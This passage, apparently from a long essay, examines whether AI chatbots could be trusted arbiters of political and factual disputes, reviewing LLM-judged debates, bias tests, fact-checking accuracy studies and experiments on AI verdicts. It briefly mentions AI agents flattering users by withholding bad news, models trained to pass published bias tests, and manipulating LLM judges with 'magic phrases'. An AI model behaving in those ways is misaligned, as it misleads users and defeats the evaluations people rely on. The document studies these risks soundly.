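Hanson thinks three rounds should be enough to make the verdict depend on how the expert evidence bears on the claim. He would also let the participants agree on a standard in advance, such as economic efficiency, so they need not argue about it each time. This turns part of a value dispute into a factual one. "Should the United States abolish ICE?" becomes "Would abolishing ICE make the economy more efficient?", which an arbiter could at least try to answer. Anyone who thinks efficiency is the wrong standard for an immigration agency will not consider the original question settled.

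The procedure has an advantage over a reply from Grok even if the verdict is no more accurate. Dana can give the judge her best evidence and see how its position changes after each round. If she loses, she can't complain that the judge never considered her side.

One of Hanson's readers replied that LLMs are too easy to manipulate, so the debate would become "a game of magic phrases". That danger is real, but the organisers could reduce it by running the same texts past several other models, which would reveal a phrase that works on only one of them. Each debater also sees what the other has written and can object to a trick. Differences in ordinary skill are harder to correct for. If Ben is much better than Dana at finding and summarising studies, he may win even when she is right.

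Another reader challenged Hanson's claim that people are, for now, much less likely to accuse an LLM of political bias than to accuse a human expert of it. The reader wrote that all sides already accuse LLMs of bias, and that nobody can refute the charge because observers can't trace how the model reached its answer. The judge's written analyses help only a little, since an LLM can give a sensible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its verdict. Hanson's debate could therefore produce a better verdict on a policy while leaving the losing side as suspicious as before.

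Ben Goldhaber would give each person an AI representative. In *Epistemics at Scale*, he starts with a technique called double crux, in which two people look for a fact that would change either one's mind. If they disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming, the crux may be whether it has crocodiles. Goldhaber has often tried this and admits that it rarely works, even between well-meaning people. After an hour they tend to give up, or they discover that each view rests on a thousand small observations, none of which is decisive.

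He thinks they simply run out of time. Google's Gemini chatbot estimated for him that lawyers spend between 750 and 2,100 hours preparing a case for the US Supreme Court. If AI agents could put that much work into any dispute, Dana's agent and Ben's could search the evidence, argue with each other and briefly summarize where the two people really differ. In the Minneapolis case, the AI agents might find that Dana and Ben would both change their minds if they learned exactly where the officer stood when he fired. Or they might find that the two agree on where he stood but disagree about when an officer may shoot. Goldhaber would count even that as a kind of success, and it would stop them from arguing about the video. But Dana and Ben would each have to trust their own agent to report bad news, and an agent that has learned to please its user may not report it.

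### Testing the arbiter from outside

Some proposals would test the arbiter before anyone relies on it. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five tools. One would extend something like Community Notes to the whole internet. AI systems would write the notes and predict which ones a large consensus of readers would find helpful, so that a note could appear before enough people had rated it. This would cost an estimated one to ten cents per post, which is cheap for anything with thousands of readers. A second tool would highlight persuasive but misleading sentences. A third would compare public figures' past statements with primary sources and later events and publish their records. Another would trace a claim through its citations to the original evidence.

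The fifth tool, a set of tests for AI systems, addresses Dana's suspicion most directly. In a "flip test", the evaluator gives the AI two scenarios identical except for the party, company or ideology involved. If the AI judges a Republican's conduct more harshly than the same conduct by a Democrat, it has a slant. Suppose a slanted arbiter fails the flip test four times out of five and an honest one always passes. If the arbiter passes after answering the ten questions, Dana's suspicion that it favours Ben falls from 18% to about 4%. Its ruling about the car then moves her from 10% to 42%, compared with 28% without the flip test.

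She would need to believe that nobody had rigged the test. A company could train its model to pass a published version, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time. The trackers of public figures' records face more determined opponents. Forethought expects people with poor records to attack the ratings and perhaps set up rival tools, so it considers open methods essential. On controversial topics, it suggests letting users name the sources they trust. But Dana and Ben would name different ones, and could end up with two sets of ratings and the same disagreement. Forethought also acknowledges, in a piece on how AI could make collective knowledge worse, that it is often hard to say what a good tool of this kind would look like.

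*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed that institutions set standards of truthfulness for AI systems and judge whether the systems meet them, both before and after release. A single institution with that power would be an obvious target, because a party or company that gained control of it could decide what every approved AI treated as true. Having several evaluators would limit the damage but give interested groups more bodies to capture. *Truthful AI* therefore considers decentralised evaluators, modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These would be harder to take over because they depend on many scattered individuals.

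However, decentralised bodies have a mixed record on political subjects. Many conservatives complain that Wikipedia leans left. Open-source projects and prediction markets do well largely because their mistakes show up fairly quickly, when the software is run or the election is held. There is no equally clear test of why two groups have different incomes. Even an evaluator that no interest group has captured can share the errors of its time. An AI that sixteenth-century physicians certified as truthful, for example, would have recommended bleeding for a fever.

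Capture is a matter of degree. Most of what people ask a chatbot has little to do with politics, and an evaluator would have to be extremely biased to spoil those answers. On the remaining questions, political balance among the evaluators may be worth more than independence from politics. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes that checkers with different political affiliations all verify the same system, so that as many people as possible trust at least one of them. Shulman mentions a precedent in the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both parties because a one-party referee would not be credible. An evenly divided body may be unable to agree on the cases that matter most, but both sides would take seriously any agreement it did reach. If each party had its own evaluator and its own approved AI, the result would be closer to the competitive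 market in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, where each camp picks the source it likes.

Giving evaluators legal force would make their judgments more consequential. According to Forethought's 2024 piece, a law against blatant falsehoods by AI systems would have some merit if judges applied it fairly and set a high threshold, but it could be very harmful if it were used to push political agendas.

### Agreeing in advance to be bound

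Parties to a commercial contract often agree to arbitration before any dispute arises. Dana and Ben could likewise choose an arbiter, fix the wording of the question and promise to act on the verdict whichever way it goes. It may help to ask them early because, as Forethought's 2024 piece argues, people may support a powerful new method of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm what they believe, and oppose it once they learn that it won't. Forethought compares this to a veil of ignorance, a philosophical device in which people choose rules before knowing whom the rules will favour. It presents the argument as plausible but offers no data.

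The figures from the earlier example show how large the difference could be. After the ten neutral questions, Dana thinks there is an 82% chance that the arbiter is reliable and an 18% chance that it always sides with Ben. She is also 90% sure that she is right about the car, so she gives herself a 67% chance of winning overall. If Ben has the opposite suspicion, that the arbiter favours Dana, he also gives himself a 67% chance. Both then have a reason to sign, although they can't both be right. Each would refuse only if losing would be more than about twice as bad as winning would be good.

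Then the arbiter rules against Dana. She still thinks the verdict is probably wrong, and if Ben had waited until now to ask whether she wanted to be bound by it, she would say no.

Signing beforehand therefore doesn't change her belief, at least in this model, but it may well change what she does. She might pay Ben the money they had bet or delete her post, and either would count as acceptance. Signing could also make correcting a post less embarrassing, because it is easier to tell her followers that she is keeping a promise than that she was wrong.

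Such an agreement would have to name a particular version of the model and keep its instructions fixed until the ruling. It would also bind only the people who made it. Two friends with a bet, or two campaigns that want a debate refereed, could sign one, but the thousands of strangers reading a thread about Renee Good would not. Those most certain that chatbots are biased against them would be the least likely to agree.

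## Tests of whether AI verdicts are accurate and politically even-handed

Every plan for an arbiter that both sides could trust relies on a test, such as ten questions with known answers or a flip test. Researchers, journalists and companies have run many tests on the chatbots people use. In one, the chatbots failed 90% of the time on questions about elections, while in another, Grok did about as well as professional fact-checkers. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure.

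### Agreement with human fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts with professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same posts, which X users had asked the bots about between February and September 2025. In the February 2026 version of the paper, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Both rates were significantly lower than the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

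A September 2026 revision changed that conclusion for Grok. Wack and Warren report that it covers 188 posts, which three hired fact-checkers rated true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%. With so few posts, chance alone could shift either figure by several points, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

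It would be easy to read 57.9% as "wrong four times in ten". But if fact-checkers contradict one another, even a perfect arbiter has to contradict some of them. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each fact-checker picks the right label with probability *p*, and otherwise picks either of the two wrong labels equally often. Two fact-checkers agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

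chance that two fact-checkers agree = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² / 2

Setting this to 59.3% gives a *p* of about 0.75, so an arbiter that was right about every post would agree with a given fact-checker only 75% of the time. On the same assumptions, an arbiter that scores 57.9% is right on 73% of the posts, slightly below the fact-checkers' 75%. The February figures would have put Grok at about 65% and the fact-checkers at 79%.

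These estimates assume that the fact-checkers and Grok make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. A misleading post may fool two fact-checkers in the same way, and their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Grok could also have found a published fact-check that one of them relied on. A panel's majority would be a better reference than any one member (with *p* at 0.75, at least two of three would be right about 84% of the time), but its members can also share a mistake.

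Much of the disagreement may be about when to call a claim uncertain rather than about what is true. Wack and Warren found the same pattern in an easier task, in which two people read 100 of Grok's replies and labelled Grok's conclusion in each as true, false, mixed or declined. The two chose the same label for 84% of the replies. Where both chose true or false, they agreed 99% of the time.

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both bots rated in 2025. On 13.6%, one bot called the post true and the other called it false. On the remaining third or so, one of them presumably gave an answer in between. So a person who dislikes Grok's verdict will quite often get a different one from Perplexity, though a flat contradiction is much rarer.

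Wack and Warren got a much higher figure with requests from January and February 2026. They took 600 of Grok's verdicts, 200 each of true, false and mixed, and gave the posts to Sonar, Perplexity's search-based model. Among the claims that Sonar could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are high partly because they leave out the difficult cases. If claims that Sonar found mixed or could not resolve count as failures to agree, agreement on Grok's true and false verdicts falls to 73%. Sonar also gave a definite answer for 167 of Grok's 200 "mixed" verdicts, rating 100 of the claims accurate and 67 inaccurate.

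Finer scales produce more disagreement. Lenz, a fact-checking company, had five frontier models rate about 1,000 user-submitted claims as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. On 63% of the claims, at least one model dissented from the majority or there was no majority. This figure counts a model as dissenting even if it says "mostly true" when the others say "true". On 23% of the claims, at least two models were two or more steps apart on the scale.

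### Finding the evidence and judging it

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or indicate that it lacked enough information.

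They scored the models by macro F1. Each of the six labels gets a score that combines how often the model was right when it used the label with what share of the claims deserving that label it found. Macro F1 is the average of the six scores, so a model can't do well just by using the most common label. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if the labels were equally common.

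Without web search, the standard models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. That is close to guessing, but the models had to match PolitiFact's graded ratings, which is harder than sorting true claims from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study by Emma Hoes and others in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to say true or false. On PolitiFact's scale, it correctly rated only 10% of the "True" claims and 47% of the "Mostly True" ones. Someone who asks whether a car ran a man over will rarely care about the difference between "false" and "pants on fire", so the low scores exaggerate how badly these models would do as arbiters.

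Models trained to reason step by step scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but the Gemini models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and that article contained the verdict used to grade the answer. Looking up an existing fact-check is sensible for an arbiter, but success in those cases is little evidence of how well the model would judge claims that nobody has checked yet.

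DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models the evidence directly. GPT-3.5 summarised about 24,000 PolitiFact articles, and a search program retrieved the summaries most similar to each claim. Scores rose by an average of 233%, and the best model, GPT-4o, went from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The researchers concluded that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it.

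The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the program retrieved six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time, and the model only had to recognise it and copy the label. Testing whether a model can weigh evidence would require removing the verdicts. The result does show that a chatbot connected to a good archive can reliably repeat what professional fact-checkers have decided, which would be useful on X, where old rumours often return.

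### Propaganda, fake pictures and elections

People usually want an arbiter for recent events. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the ratings company NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one like "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

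In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by rejecting the false claim, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise about the monastery.

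The rule is strict about the order in which an answer presents information. One question was about a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as successes. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were unlike those people normally ask.

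NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures. An AI answer failed completely if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed completely if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, although Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's. This comparison is more useful than the three-quarters figure for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or search the web.

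However, every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that answered "no, that's propaganda" to everything would have received full marks. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a true or false verdict on posts that X users questioned in early 2026, it judged 51.4% of them true. If about half of what people doubt is true, a chatbot that always said no would be wrong about half the time. A test of an arbiter needs both true and false claims that sound like the opposite of what they are.

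Pictures and videos seem to be harder for AI systems to check. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) about material it was investigating and reported 39 major errors from a five-month period. Many involved fake or mislabelled images. Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT, Grok and both Gemini 2.5 models accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

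Some errors continued after Full Fact had published the correct answer. Both Gemini 2.5 models still identified the Artemis picture as real, and Grok did the same with a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Published fact-checks don't help if the chatbot doesn't find the right one, which may be difficult when the user asks about an image rather than a written claim.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot convert its 39 errors into an error rate to compare with NPR's. It also reached the models through the companies' developer interfaces, and the choice of interface can affect results. In the February 2026 version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok models used this way agreed with fact-checkers more often than Grok's bot on X did.

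The worst results come from Forum AI, which had experts judge how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in their election answers, the chatbots "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". An answer failed if it fell short on any of the three. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half of the election answers failed only for bias or source selection.

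Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that, across all subjects in Forum AI's test, about 30% of the answers had at least one factual error and about 15% cited media controlled by a foreign state. An answer with one wrong date and a correct conclusion would count among the 30%. NPR ignored small errors and checked whether the chatbot got the main point right, so a chatbot could do badly on Forum AI's test and well on NPR's with the same answers.

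AI services also do poorly on local questions. The newsletter anchorchange, by one of Forum AI's experts, describes a test by the British think tank Demos on three real Scottish constituencies. AI services gave misinformation in answer to 34% of the questions. They invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and claimed that voters needed identification at polling stations when they did not. Few people write about a single constituency, so a chatbot has little to draw on and may guess. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that, on the US midterms, chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

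It is hard to say how fast accuracy is improving, because the testers keep changing the questions. *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (The Next Web, 2026) cites NewsGuard figures showing that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In NPR's July 2026 test, about a quarter of the chatbots' answers fell short. But NPR tested six chatbots rather than ten, used different stories, and marked the answers by a stricter rule, so the two figures don't show a trend.

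Wartime tests of Grok have the same problem. DFRLab examined about 130,000 posts from the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts on material users showed it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers during the 2026 war. But ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, and Grok was most likely to have found a good source in those replies.

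NPR collected its answers in July 2026 and Full Fact published its results in August, so neither result covers the stronger models that companies released that autumn. A model that reasons better could still repeat a false story if it finds only false pages. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. A working paper by Wack, which NPR also describes, found that AI tools are more often wrong where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Both conditions are common in the first hours of a breaking story and in obscure local disputes.

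Users can easily get better answers from existing models by asking them to try again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks the chatbot to take a "second whack" at the question by rereading the evidence and sources and summarising them. The second answer is usually better, so X users who accept Grok's first reply often get a worse answer than they could have.

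### Why accuracy tests can miss slant

None of the accuracy figures above shows whether an arbiter's errors favor one party. Suppose an arbiter gives 100 verdicts on political claims and gets 90 right. If five of its ten errors help each party, it is even-handed. If all ten help the Democrats, its accuracy is still 90%, but Republicans have good reason to complain.

Counting verdicts by party doesn't show whether an AI is even-handed. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. This could reflect slant, or the Republican posts people asked about may have contained more false claims, which would fit earlier work using professional fact-checkers and ordinary people's judgements. Equal rates of "false" verdicts would be a sign of fairness only if both parties' supporters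 posted equally accurate claims, which isn't guaranteed.

Researchers have therefore looked for measures of slant that don't require judging who is right. Some compare a chatbot's answers to matched questions from both sides, some ask users how slanted the answers seem, and others look for answers that both sides approve of.

### Matched questions

Matched tests, such as Forethought's flip test, give the AI two requests that differ only in their politics. AI companies have had a commercial reason to run such tests since July 2025, when President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

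Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for one party's policy and a matching request to argue for the other's. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. A chatbot would fail a pair if, for example, it wrote three strong paragraphs for one side and only a list of caveats for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

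Using Claude to grade Claude invites suspicion, but Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's judgement on 92% of the pairs. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. As with the fact-checkers, human disagreement limits how precisely anyone can determine the right score. The two AI graders may also agree because they share a blind spot.

OpenAI had published its own method a month earlier, using about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader looked for several kinds of bias: giving political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, or refusing to answer without good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions increased the models'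 bias more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any political bias, but most of those conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

Both tests mostly measure how a chatbot discusses politics, rather than how well it settles factual disputes. A chatbot should put equal effort into arguing for and against stricter gun laws, but it should not give equally sympathetic answers to "Did the car run him over?" and "Did the car miss him?", because at most one of them can be answered "yes". A test of an arbiter would need pairs of claims that help opposite parties and are equally well supported, such as two exaggerations of about the same size, one about each party's record on crime. The two sides don't trust each other to judge which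 claims match in this way, so the results would be more convincing if both sides chose the pairs together before seeing any answers.

OpenAI also left web search out of its test, because search is a separate system that picks its own sources. For breaking news, the slant may well come from search. In the Stanford-led study, the sources that OpenAI's search models cited were overwhelmingly credible by NewsGuard's ratings but leaned left, even after DeVerna and colleagues excluded PolitiFact. They measured a site's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, so a health agency's website would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats linked to it, whatever it said. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the lean comes from the models, from their search systems or from which outlets publish reliable work online.

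Sources can give AI answers a political slant that nobody intended. Miyazaki and Hall had five AI models from three companies give voting advice in Japan and found that all five recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although the country has other left-leaning parties. They traced this to what the models could read online. Japan's major news outlets block AI companies from reading their sites, while the Communist Party's pages are unusually open. A matched test in English, with search turned off, would not have detected this slant. The language of a question can also affect the answer. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

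### Users' ratings of slant

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans, rather than an AI, to judge which way 24 models' answers to 30 political questions leaned. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Democrats and Republicans both saw a lean, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more hesitant and people rated them as less slanted.

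This measure of perceived slant is relevant to acceptance because an arbiter that half the country thinks is slanted will have trouble settling anything, even if that half is mistaken. But people rate an answer against their own beliefs, so even a neutral source can look slanted to both sides, as it did in the model by Gentzkow and colleagues. Stronger evidence of slant is that Democrats also saw a left lean in answers that presumably suited them, which a simple preference for one's own side wouldn't produce.

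The different methods agree at least that OpenAI's models are less even-handed than Google's. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that when the Washington Post tested chatbots on controversial political questions in July 2026, ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides. Users had put the two companies' models in the same order a year earlier, and so had Anthropic's matched requests. The models had changed in the meantime, and two of the three methods did not rely on the public's impressions, so the difference is probably real, but its size is unclear. In Forum AI's test, experts found that nearly a quarter of all answers from the four chatbots were not politically neutral. That is a much worse result than most of Anthropic's scores, but the experts judged single answers rather than pairs.

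### Answers that both sides approve of

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a standard he calls "maximum equal approval". On a controversial question, the best answer is one that people on each side approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. An answer that only 20% of each side approves of falls short, as does one that 90% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans approve of. The idea resembles the rule that decides which Community Notes appear.

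This standard works well for disputes of value, such as whether the United States should abolish ICE. A chatbot can hardly do better than give an answer that supporters and opponents both recognise as a fair account of their reasons. On a question of fact, however, the standard can reward the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks whether Renee Good ran over the ICE agent, and a survey tests three replies. The approval figures here are invented.

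| Reply | Is it accurate? | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. He is still standing as the car drives away, though it may have touched him." | Yes | 80% | 40% |
| "Accounts of the incident differ, and people should wait for the investigation." | Yes, but it avoids the question | 55% | 55% |
| "Yes, she ran him over." | No | 5% | 65% |

The first reply fits the footage and answers the question, but the second scores higher under the standard. A chatbot trained to maximise equal approval would learn to be vague whenever the facts were unwelcome to one party, and vaguer the more firmly that party's supporters believed something false. A successful campaign of lies would therefore change its answers.

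The standard would do less harm if it applied only to replies that had already passed a test of accuracy and answered the question. "No, he was still standing" and "No, he was still standing, but the car may have touched him, which is hard to see from some angles" are both true. The second includes something many Democrats did not believe and explains to Republicans why people who saw a different clip might have reached another conclusion. If more Republicans approve of it, the arbiter has gained some acceptance without losing accuracy. But someone must still run the accuracy test first, so approval can't replace the judgement about who is right.

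### Does moving people to the centre count as neutral?

John Burn-Murdoch's test for the Financial Times found that chatbots nudge people towards the centre, which has encouraged the hope that AI will calm politics down. A critic in UnHerd disputes the analysis. Even if the critic is wrong, the test measures the direction in which chatbots push people, which is different from accuracy and slant as the other tests measure them.

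On a question of value, the centre is one position among others. A chatbot that always recommends a compromise on abortion or immigration favours people who already wanted one, and committed supporters of either side could fairly call that a slant. The centre also changes over time. Moderate opinion in the United States once opposed interracial marriage, and a chatbot that drew people towards that view would have been neither neutral nor right.

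A factual claim is not more likely to be true because it falls between two opposing claims. The truth may lie between the claim that the car crushed the agent and the claim that it never came near him, as it seems to here. But if one person says that a vaccine has killed a million people and another says that it has killed very few, an arbiter that settles on half a million has made a terrible mistake. Burn-Murdoch's result would be good news about factual disputes if the chatbots moved people from false beliefs to more accurate ones. To find out, a tester would have to compare people's beliefs with the evidence before and after the conversation, rather than with the average voter's opinion.

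## Experiments that show people a verdict and say who gave it

Accurate verdicts will settle few disputes if people reject them because a machine produced them. To test whether they do, a researcher can show everyone in an experiment the same verdict, such as "False: the agent is still standing as the car drives away". Half the participants, chosen at random, read that it came from an AI, and the rest that it came from professional fact-checkers. Only the attribution differs, so it is the likely cause if the two halves end up with different beliefs.

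Most of these experiments also have a control group that sees the claim without a verdict. Comparing the AI group with the control group shows how much an AI verdict changes people's beliefs, and comparing it with the fact-checker group shows whether it matters who gave the verdict. An AI verdict may greatly reduce belief in a false claim and still do no better than a fact-checker's.

Researchers then ask whether participants believe the claim, whether they would share it and how biased the verdict seemed. Many also calculate discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 30 points. If warnings lower those figures to 40% and 10%, she is more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

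### What the word "AI" does to a verdict

Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments with 3,978 people. They presented fact-checks either as the work of humans or as AI-assisted, meaning that an AI had written the fact-check or had found one that humans wrote. Fact-checks presented as AI-assisted still improved discernment, even among readers who did not already have a positive opinion of AI. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when it was presented as AI-assisted.

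People also don't seem to discount other political writing when they are told an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled.

Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes an experiment in which 291 Americans saw headlines in mock social media posts. A label said that an AI or a human fact-checker had found the post false, and it gave contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or offered no explanation. Participants trusted the two kinds of fact-checker about equally, although with only about 49 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. One explanation for the similar levels of trust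 is that people hold two opposite assumptions about machines.

Liao, Lee and colleagues, who ran this experiment, call the two assumptions the positive and negative machine heuristics, or mental shortcuts (*When an AI Says It Is False*, 2026). The positive one is that a machine is more objective and precise than a person, and the negative one is that it lacks human judgement. People who made the first assumption trusted the AI more, people who made the second trusted it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out across the whole sample.

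Participants considered AI good at spotting telltale signs of a dubious post, but preferred humans for piecing evidence together. The negative assumption was more common when the fact-checker relied on evidence, although participants understood that method better than a comment on wording. This is a problem for an AI arbiter, because a dispute like the one about the Minneapolis shooting requires comparing footage from several cameras, which is the kind of work people think machines do badly.

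If the positive assumption prevails, it achieves much of what the elaborate proposals for a trustworthy arbiter were meant to achieve. Someone who assumes that machines have no politics won't suspect, as Dana does, that the arbiter secretly favours Ben. But that person would trust a slanted AI as readily as an honest one.

### Verdicts that go against one's own side

Believing that a source is objective should matter most when its verdict is unwelcome. The University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online* summarises an experiment by Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor that tested this. Participants read a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that accused one of the two parties of misconduct, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. They then read a correction credited either to scientists or to an AI.

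People found the false story more credible if it attacked the party they opposed. When the correction came from an AI, their politics had less influence on how they judged the correction. They were more likely to call it objective and balanced, even if it cleared the party they opposed, and they trusted the story less afterwards. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the bias shrank.

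Myojung Chung and colleagues got a similar result with 645 Americans, in work summarised by the Institute for Public Relations. Participants saw a correction of a false post about Democrats or Republicans, credited to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI. Partisan bias was weaker when the label named the AI or the crowd, but not when it named experts, alone or with an AI. If this holds up, a platform that advertises human supervision of its AI could make the AI less appealing to partisans, even if the supervision makes the verdicts more accurate.

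*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) compares the influence of ChatGPT with that of Ground News, a service that compares and rates news coverage. In the experiment, 1,000 people judged 21 political headlines on a scale from 0 to 10. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether the headline was accurate, and others saw a rating of political lean from Ground News. The Ground News ratings had a strong effect when they fitted a person's politics, but people discounted them otherwise. ChatGPT's assessments worked about equally well across political groups.

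The two labels gave different information, so the AI's apparent advantage may come from what the labels said rather than who issued them. ChatGPT's labels rated a headline's accuracy, whereas Ground News's gave its political leaning. People also still responded to ChatGPT's assessments in a somewhat partisan way. Liberals reacted most strongly when ChatGPT labeled a headline inaccurate, and conservatives reacted less.

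### Does an AI label help more with conservatives or with progressives?

Two experiments seem to have produced opposite results. For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann recruited 1,450 American Republicans in September 2025 and had them use an imitation of Facebook, where they could like, share or comment on posts. Each saw 17 posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading and five true. Some posts had no label, and the others had a label credited to independent fact-checkers, other users or an AI.

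Among the 1,209 people who reacted to at least one post, the engagement rate for misleading posts was 57.5% without a label. A label from fact-checkers lowered it by 1.0 percentage point, which could have been chance. A label from other users lowered it by 2.1 points and one from an AI by 2.3. The 1.3-point difference between the AI and fact-checker labels held in every robustness check, but the difference between the user and fact-checker labels did not. Hegemann had predicted before collecting the data that AI would do worse than fact-checkers, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the result.

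The labels also improved discernment. They widened the gap between how often participants engaged with true posts and with misleading ones from 1.5 to 4.4 percentage points in favor of true posts. These effects are small. Per 1,000 views of a misleading post, the AI label prevented about 23 of 575 reactions. Comments also counted as engagement, so a Republican who wrote "this is false" under a post was recorded the same way as one who shared it approvingly.

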